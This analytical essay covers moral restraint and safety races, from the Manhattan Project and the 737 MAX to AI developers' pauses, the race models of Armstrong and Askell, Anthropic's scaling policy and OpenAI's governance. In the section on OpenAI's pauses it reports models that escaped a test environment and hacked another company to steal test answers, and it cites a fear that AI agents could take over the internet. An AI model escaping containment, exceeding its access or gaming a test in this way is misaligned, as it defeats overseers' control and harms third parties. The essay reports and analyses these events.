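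Rotblat later wrote about why the others stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work and wanted to postpone the moral debate until after the test. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. This is his view of people he disagreed with, and hoping to save lives was a moral reason too, so we can't treat everyone who stayed as indifferent.

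Rotblat's departure made no visible difference to the bomb, which the United States tested about seven months later. The project employed thousands of people and could replace one physicist. He could withdraw only his own labour, whereas Arkhipov was standing next to the man who could give the order.

The threat of arrest may have mattered more than the accusation of spying. Seeing someone openly refuse can lead others to refuse, as it did in Milgram's experiments, but Rotblat's colleagues heard a cover story about his family, so they had no example to follow.

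### A pause that held and a treaty that didn't

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, and some worried that bacteria carrying dangerous genes could escape from a laboratory. The biochemist Paul Berg, who had already postponed one of his own experiments for this reason, met a small group of colleagues in April 1974. That July they published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to stop until an international conference could assess the risks. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that many scientists protested but everybody observed the moratorium. More than 130 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume the work under strict guidelines, although some prominent participants objected.

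The pause on recombinant DNA experiments is the best example of voluntary restraint in the history of dangerous technology, but the scientists gave up little. It lasted about seven months and, according to Time's *Doomsday*, covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as those with animal tumour viruses, so researchers could do other work in the meantime. There was also hardly any money at stake yet. Genentech, the company that turned the technique into a business, wasn't founded until 1976.

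It would also have been hard to benefit from cheating. A scientist gains from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden one would have revealed the violation to every colleague and funding agency. Violations were therefore likely to be detected even without inspectors. Scientists had other selfish reasons to cooperate. In a case study of Asilomar, Grace discusses the risks of legal liability and future legislation, along with commercial involvement and the size of the field.

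We don't know whether the pause prevented any harm. The dangers turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and regulators later relaxed the rules. But Berg's group couldn't know that in 1974, and the pause depended on someone being worried enough to write the letter.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, in 1972. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that it was starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the same time. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants, which worked under the cover of civilian ministries, the Academy of Sciences and a supposed pharmaceutical complex called Biopreparat. The West learned the full scale of the programme only after senior scientists defected in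 1989 and 1992.

The Convention had no system of inspections, and from the outside a laboratory growing anthrax for vaccines looks much like one growing it for weapons. The Soviet Union could therefore expect to cheat without being caught. Military rivalry was enough of a motive, even without profit. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas think Soviet officials increased anthrax production at least partly because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. A country that cooperates only if others do, but can't see what they are doing, may respond to a violation that never happened. But the Soviet officials' mistaken belief can't explain the whole programme, which began in the 1920s.

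The Soviet biological weapons program stayed secret for a discouragingly long time. *Biohazard*, Alibek's insider memoir, describes a network of more than forty sites. If 100 people at each of 40 sites understood what their work was for, 4,000 people could have told the outside world between 1972 and 1989. But many employees knew only their own part, and anyone who talked faced severe punishment. Others may have thought their country needed the weapons.

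The Soviet Union would probably have made biological weapons even without the treaty. The treaty may have restrained governments that meant to comply, but it provided no way to identify those that didn't.

### Reactor operators who paid for each other's accidents

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* recounts that the heads of American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year, before the presidential commission on the accident had published its final report. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that the companies supported INPO because they recognised that any one of them could affect all the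 others. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees considers INPO a surprising success of self-regulation.

INPO uses more than embarrassment to hold companies to account. James Ellis, its former head, lists numerical grades, tough language, pressure from the industry and insurance rates among its methods. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it then gained more authority. It can take a problem to a company's board, much as a regulator climbs the enforcement pyramid, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. Its reports stay confidential, which probably makes staff more candid but prevents the public from checking the grades.

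Insurance gives even a selfish operator a reason to care about other plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators contribute after a major accident at any one of them. The U.S. *Senate Hearing 107-666* puts the cover at about $9 billion per accident, most of it from premiums that operators pay only after an accident. With about 100 reactors, that is up to $90 million per reactor. A careless plant with a 1 percent chance of such an accident each year would impose an expected cost of up to $900,000 a year on every other reactor. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and thinks a plant outside the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would find insurance nearly impossible to get. But operators share losses only up to the limit, so the arrangement gives them less reason to worry about a catastrophe that costs far more than $9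 billion.

Safety was also good for business. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* describes 1998 modelling in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An industry source put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. Most electricity companies in 1979 also had regional monopolies, so a company that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to a less careful one.

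It is hard to say how much INPO achieved by itself. The modelling covered shutdowns, not serious accidents. The government regulator also kept its legal powers throughout and changed its rules after Three Mile Island. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil drilling in 2010, the commission's co-chairman said such a body would have to add to strong federal regulation, not replace it, according to Claims Journal (2010). Some developers of new reactors now doubt that they need as much cooperation as INPO asks for. A young company with little money and no existing plants also has less to lose from another company's accident.

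### Getting people in aviation to report problems

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) traces the American system for reporting aviation incidents to this crash.

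The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the space agency NASA set up the reporting system in 1976. NASA receives the reports and removes the names, and the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* bars the FAA from using them to discipline anyone, except for crimes and accidents. The FAA still acts when it learns of a violation from another source. According to NASA, though, the FAA can waive the penalty for someone who has filed a report if the violation was inadvertent and the person hasn't been found guilty of another in the past five years.

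Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude by mistake. The penalty is 10, the FAA would discover the mistake one time in twenty, and the pilot values warning others at 4. If reporting guaranteed punishment, it would raise the expected penalty from 0.5 to 10, and the pilot would keep quiet. With the waiver, reporting removes even the 0.5, so a purely self-interested pilot would report too. The FAA loses little deterrence, because people can't decide to avoid mistakes they don't know they are making, although a penalty might have made some pilots more careful.

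NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* counts more than two million reports. The total shows that people will report when it is safe, but not how many crashes the reports prevented, and some pilots may file mainly for protection. The waiver of penalties also doesn't protect anyone who hides a danger on purpose.

People who knew about the dangers of the Boeing 737 MAX worked for the company that would lose money if they reported them. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The FAA had delegated much of the MAX's certification to Boeing employees known as authorized representatives, who were supposed to act on the FAA's behalf.

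*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes strong pressure on Boeing to compete with a new Airbus plane. Boeing wanted to spare its customers simulator training for pilots, which could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone, CBS News reports. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and training. An authorized representative agreed. Four authorized representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, which the pilot considered "catastrophic". The committee's staff found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

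Some of these people did have a conscience. One representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and a representative raised similar concerns in 2016, but only inside Boeing. In a company survey that year, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, urged the general manager to consider halting production, as the military would. According to Pierson, the manager replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation.

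If a representative had told the FAA about the single sensor, the agency might have required two, as Boeing used after the crashes. But the FAA's managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, so a warning might not have been enough. One party's staff wrote the report, though they relied heavily on Boeing's own emails and on interviews. The report also acknowledges that the representatives did not always break the rules by staying silent.

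The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes in 2019. It began to return this authority in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that the two found similar production quality, and it fully restored Boeing's authority in July 2026. This comparison is better evidence than a promise, but Boeing knew that the FAA was watching. The comparison also covered only certificates issued at the end of production, while the problem with MCAS was in the design. Congress tightened the approval of designs after the crashes, which greatly delayed the smaller MAX 7, according to Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). Whistleblowers have told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA offices remained understaffed and that delegation still exposed employees to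 undue pressure.

### Heroes without a comparison group

We know about Arkhipov because somebody eventually told the story, which the submarine commanders had tried to suppress for almost 40 years. Arkhipov himself disliked the publicity. We are even less likely to hear about an officer who confirms a false alarm as real before a superior cancels it.

Refusal can look far more common than it is if historians are more likely to hear about officers who refused than about those who complied. Suppose that in 100 close calls, 10 officers refuse to go along with a mistaken alarm or order, and 90 comply but someone else prevents the disaster. If historians hear about half of the refusals but only one of the 90 who complied, they will know of five officers who refused and one who complied, so the refusal rate will appear to be 83 percent instead of 10 percent.

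Accidents create the opposite bias. The House committee collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records because two planes had crashed, and its staff looked for everyone who had known about the danger and kept quiet. Nobody does this for a plane that lands safely, so we hear little about engineers who spoke up and got a bad design changed. We would need a complete record of safety concerns, including those that came to nothing, to know how often people speak up. Aviation's voluntary incident reports come closest, but they leave out people who chose not to file one.

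### Comparing the cases

| Case | Number of actors | Visibility of violations | Commercial stakes | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | A few officers | None outside the submarine | None | Minutes |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Several levels of command | Superiors could check the alarm | None | Minutes |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | One project, thousands of staff | Secret | Low | Months |
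| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small research field | High, through publication | Low | Months |
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972 | One government, dozens of sites | Very low | None | Years |
| INPO, from 1979 | Dozens of companies | High to inspectors | High, but safety often paid | Usually months or years |
| Aviation incident reports, from 1976 | Many thousands of people | Often low without a report | Moderate | Often weeks or longer |
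| Boeing 737 MAX | One manufacturer | High inside Boeing, low outside | Very high | Years |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures seems to be whether others could see what the people involved were doing. Other scientists could see a breach of the DNA moratorium, and INPO's inspectors could see a badly run plant. But outsiders couldn't see inside the Soviet institutes, and the FAA didn't know what Boeing's representatives knew. The number of actors is a poorer guide, since dozens of nuclear companies cooperated while a single government and a single manufacturer failed. Having few actors reduces the number of people who might cause a disaster, but it doesn't prevent those who remain from causing one.

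High commercial stakes made the Boeing case worse, but the Soviet programme shows that removing profit isn't enough when rivals fear each other. The DNA moratorium also doesn't prove that scientists will pause whenever they are worried, because those who paused didn't have a fortune to gain by continuing.

Time to react affects what kind of safeguard can work. No regulator could have reached B-59 in time, so the outcome depended on who was on the tower and how well they judged what they saw. At Boeing there were years to act, including more than four months between the two crashes. Eight hand-picked cases can't show which feature matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together. Military projects, for example, are usually both secret and non-commercial.

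The hidden test result at the AI company most resembles the 737 MAX case, because a lot of money is at stake and only insiders know about the danger. The two engineers would need someone outside the company whom they could safely tell and who had the power to delay the release.

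## How AI developers behave when safety costs them

A safety race is a competition in which each developer gains by cutting precautions, though all would prefer that none did. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of how careful the losers were.

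A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ, so a high µ means that skill counts for more than taking risks. Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how skilled anybody is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, so it also loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

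s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

When µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If e falls to 0.5, the chance falls to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five.

The teams take these risks even though none of them wants a disaster. Good motives can make the race more dangerous, because a developer who believes that a rival would use AI to harm people has a high e.

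In most versions of the model, the danger also increases when teams know more about each other. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, there is no risk if neither team knows anyone's skill. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own skill, and 42 percent if each also knows the other's. A leader who can see a rival close behind takes few precautions, while one with a big lead can take more. The harmful information in the model is about skill, not precautions, so this result is consistent with the evidence from earlier technologies that people behave better when others can see what they do. A company could publish its safety tests without revealing how close it is to its next breakthrough.

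### Changing the payoffs

A table of payoffs for two developers, A and B, shows the same problem more simply. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A cuts corners** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by cutting corners instead of 6. If B cuts corners, A gets 3 by doing the same instead of 1. Either way A gains 2 by cutting corners, and so does B. Both therefore cut corners and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by being careful. Trust alone doesn't help, because A would cut corners even if it were certain that B would be careful. A would be careful whatever B did if A's head counted the harm from cutting corners as a loss of more than 2.

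Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, reply that the payoffs can change. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They argue that developers are more likely to be careful if they trust each other, gain more from shared caution, lose less by being the only careful one, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, or lose more when everyone cuts corners.

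Suppose fines and wary customers reduce the payoff for exploiting a careful rival from 8 to 5. A then does better by being careful if B is careful too, but still does better by cutting corners if B does. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, A should be careful when

6p + (1 − p) > 5p + 3(1 − p)

which means that p must be more than two-thirds. If customers also pay extra for safety, so that the only careful developer gets 2 instead of 1, p needs to be only more than half. Trust can therefore make the difference once exploiting a careful rival no longer pays.

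Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the cost of failures. They admit that AI may not fit the race model, since later entrants to a market often do better by learning from the first. They also treat companies as purely profit-driven for the sake of the argument, but warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling. If one company expects another to care only about profit, it will think the other is less likely to prioritize safety and will cut corners too.

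In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to human-level AI first, and to help that project instead. In the race model, this would reduce e to zero, but OpenAI would decide which projects qualified.

### Refusing the Pentagon

The Pentagon penalized Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk after the company asked for limits on how the military could use its model Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

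A federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September 2026, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

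Anthropic's leaders may have refused because they thought these uses were wrong. A self-interested company might also have refused, either to keep employees and customers who would have objected or because it expected the government to give in. The moral explanation is somewhat better supported, since the penalty was real and Anthropic went to court instead of accepting the terms. But outsiders can't tell how much it would have lost by agreeing. Refusing a customer also doesn't necessarily delay the next model, so the dispute is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept falling behind its competitors.

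### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had slowed model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

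OpenAI paused even though its closest rival did not. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. So a developer can stop for a while even if a competitor carries on. But OpenAI released its new model, GPT-6 Astra, about two weeks after announcing the pause. If cutting corners for a year is worth 2, as in the table, and the gain builds up evenly, two weeks of it is worth less than 0.1.

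OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he may well have been worried about what a stronger model could do. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Another breach could have brought lawsuits and tighter government restrictions, and officials had already made OpenAI delay the full release of an earlier model. The danger was also known outside the company. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion and told law enforcement before OpenAI realised that its own tests were responsible. Nolan adds that OpenAI's safety policy included a pledge to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk. By 7 August, the company thought Astra might have reached that level for hacking. The pause is some evidence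 that a written promise can affect what a company does, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI acted out of conscience or self-interest.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), this pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and came after a research model gained limited internet access. By then the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The lost time might have bothered investors, but probably less than another Hugging Face incident would have.

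In late November, Anthropic delayed the general release of its next model by six weeks to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. If investors reward a delay, even a selfish executive who owns shares has a reason to delay. That is encouraging for safety, but it makes the delay poor evidence of character. Still, Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September and couldn't be sure how the market would react. Anthropic was also facing growing criticism, though, from people in AI safety who had once been its closest allies,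 so the delay could have helped its reputation even if its shares had fallen.

### Leaving before the shares arrive

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that he was leaving the industry.

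Coxon's resignation is better evidence of a moral motive than the companies' pauses, because he gave up something that two more months of work would have secured. Self-interest could still have played a part. His post has had more than 115 million views, and fame can lead to money. He also still owns OpenAI shares, which would have made leaving easier and could have given him a reason to damage Anthropic. But he criticised both companies, and his OpenAI shares could lose value if his warning led to stricter rules. Nobody has published the size of his Anthropic grant, so it isn't clear how much he sacrificed.

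His resignation is much weaker evidence of misconduct at Anthropic. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. That paranoia would correspond to a high value of e in the race model.

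Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended (alignment science), publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. He may stay because he can reduce the risk from inside, and he also has a job and perhaps shares to lose. The facts don't show which matters more, although a purely selfish manager would be unlikely to have said this publicly while his employer was preparing to sell shares.

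If people like Coxon leave and people like Hubinger stay, the effect on a company depends on which group is more concerned. Suppose ten researchers have levels of concern from 1 to 10. If the three most concerned resign, the average falls from 5.5 to 4, and those who remain may find it easier to agree to a risky release. But Coxon could say publicly why he left, which Joseph Rotblat couldn't do when he left the Manhattan Project. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon.

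### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was slightly more than half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model. Those 11 may still have protected their weights, since good security can be secret, but outsiders, including competitors deciding whether to trust them, couldn't check whether they had kept their promise.

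Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies later adopted similar policies. The idea was to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to be safer.

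The policy has since become more flexible. In May 2025, the month it activated stricter safeguards for some models, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users, not from the few employees who could steal a model. That could be true, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

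The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), now in force, says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

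Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

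These promises make Anthropic a conditional cooperator. They don't cover a close race with a careless rival, which is where the race model predicts the most danger. The evidence about competitors may also be hard to get. If four competitors each have an 80 percent chance of proving that their precautions are strong, the chance that all four succeed is only 41 percent. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't promise to.

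OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such adjustment.

Whether a careful developer should carry on depends on how much it influences its rivals. Suppose its own models add 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe, and rivals would create a risk of 10 percent if it stopped. Carrying on is safer only if its research and example reduce the rivals' risk by more than 1 percentage point, for example to 8 percent, which would make the total 9 percent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this influence, and a company that profits from carrying on has a reason to overestimate it.

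PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf instead says that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer serves its interests and is showing that it is open for business. Either explanation would account for the new policy, so the change alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

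The way Anthropic made the change is slightly more informative. It published its reasons and admitted that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up hard commitments, but considers it more honest to break them openly now than silently later. People still disagree about how firm the old promise was. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the policy was clearly presented as unconditional. Employees who joined Anthropic because of that promise may have reason to feel misled, even if the new policy is wiser.

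### Asking someone else to stop the race

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but they didn't yet ask anybody to slow down. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

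The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces estimates, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Anthropic may attract more people who worry about AI. But its employees may also have felt safer signing, or under more pressure to sign, because their chief executive had signed.

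Signing the statement doesn't show that someone would put safety ahead of their own interests. In the payoff table, two knaves would each get 6 instead of 3 if an outside authority made them both careful, so even they would welcome one, as a moral person would. Knaves and moral people differ only when a developer has to be careful alone, and the signers were asking for a world in which no developer has to do that.

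But the statement could still help. Signers from rival companies now know that they share a worry, and Askell and colleagues argue that such common knowledge can be critical for starting cooperation. In the version of the game where a developer gets 5 for exploiting a careful rival, the statement could raise p above two-thirds. In the original game, where the developer gets 8, it wouldn't change what either developer does.

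Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet.

He committed Anthropic to acting alone only in admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with continuing access like that of employees. Limits on the pace of progress would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then with authoritarian governments. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant to reassure companies that would otherwise refuse, but it also means that his proposal,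 like the employees' statement, would appeal to a selfish company.

How a company responds to a specific proposed constraint is better evidence than its general appeals for restraint. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company could sincerely want a slowdown and still think a particular bill was badly written. But if it opposed every enforceable version, its general appeals would deserve little trust.

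AI developers face enormous financial and political pressure not to slow down. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the payoff table, he is assuming that p is zero. If he is right about China, caution would be the better choice only if being the only careful country were worth more than 3.

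Amodei and the employees who signed the statement could be sincere and still continue their work, like conditional cooperators who stop contributing when they can't rely on others. This makes it hard for colleagues, regulators and even the people themselves to tell whether they are acting in good conscience or making an excuse.

A developer that gave up a fortune because of a danger nobody else knew about would be much better evidence of character, but outsiders would rarely hear of it. If the head of an AI company delayed a release because of two engineers' doubts, the public might see only that the product was three months late.

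## How AI companies are governed and who can refuse a release

If the head of an AI company won't delay a dangerous release, someone else may have the legal power to force a delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given such powers to people whose job is to put the public ahead of profit. But those people still have to find out about the danger, want to stop the release, and resist pressure from everyone who would lose money from a delay.

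### OpenAI's board crisis

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. According to Weiss (2026), the arrangement capped the returns of investors and employees and required managers to put safety before profit. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, even if investors objected.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, recounts that employees revolted, investors put huge pressure on the board, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, he was reinstated to stop him from going to Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor, with key members of his team.

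The directors could legally dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Suppose they valued OpenAI at 10 under a new chief executive they trusted, 6 under Altman, and 0 if the staff left. They would do better to take him back if the chance of a walkout was above 40 percent, because at 40 percent the expected value of keeping him out was also 6 (10 × 0.6). Directors who cared only about safety might have made the same choice, since the staff could have built the same systems at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no control. Many employees may have sincerely trusted Altman, but they also had money at stake, even with a cap on their returns.

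Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review blamed the crisis at OpenAI on a breakdown in trust, though Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, wrote afterwards that the board had acted because of safety concerns. The crisis is therefore better evidence of whether directors could remove a chief executive than of what they would have done about a dangerous model.

Directors who can't believe their chief executive can't easily judge whether a model is safe. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) notes that former OpenAI directors have testified that Altman misled them. If that is true, no voting rule could have solved the board's problem.

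### OpenAI's structure since 2025

In late 2024, OpenAI announced plans to overhaul this structure, and critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the eventual settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the company and can appoint and remove every director. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's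 own safety thresholds.

Management normally decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone designated to act for him, decides whether the model is safe enough. If that decision is wrong, the committee has to notice and step in.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill says "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, where he may hear about problems the Foundation would otherwise miss.

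The Foundation's stake in OpenAI could tempt even a director who owns no shares to oppose delaying a release. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and a delay reduced its value by 2 percent, the Foundation would have $5.2 billion less to spend on good causes. A generous director might find that loss harder to accept than the loss of a bonus.

### What the duty to balance requires

There is little experience of public benefit corporations as large as OpenAI or Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) names only a few that are publicly traded, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, and all of them are much smaller.

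The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter shows how a company's legal form can change what its directors may do. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to control a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

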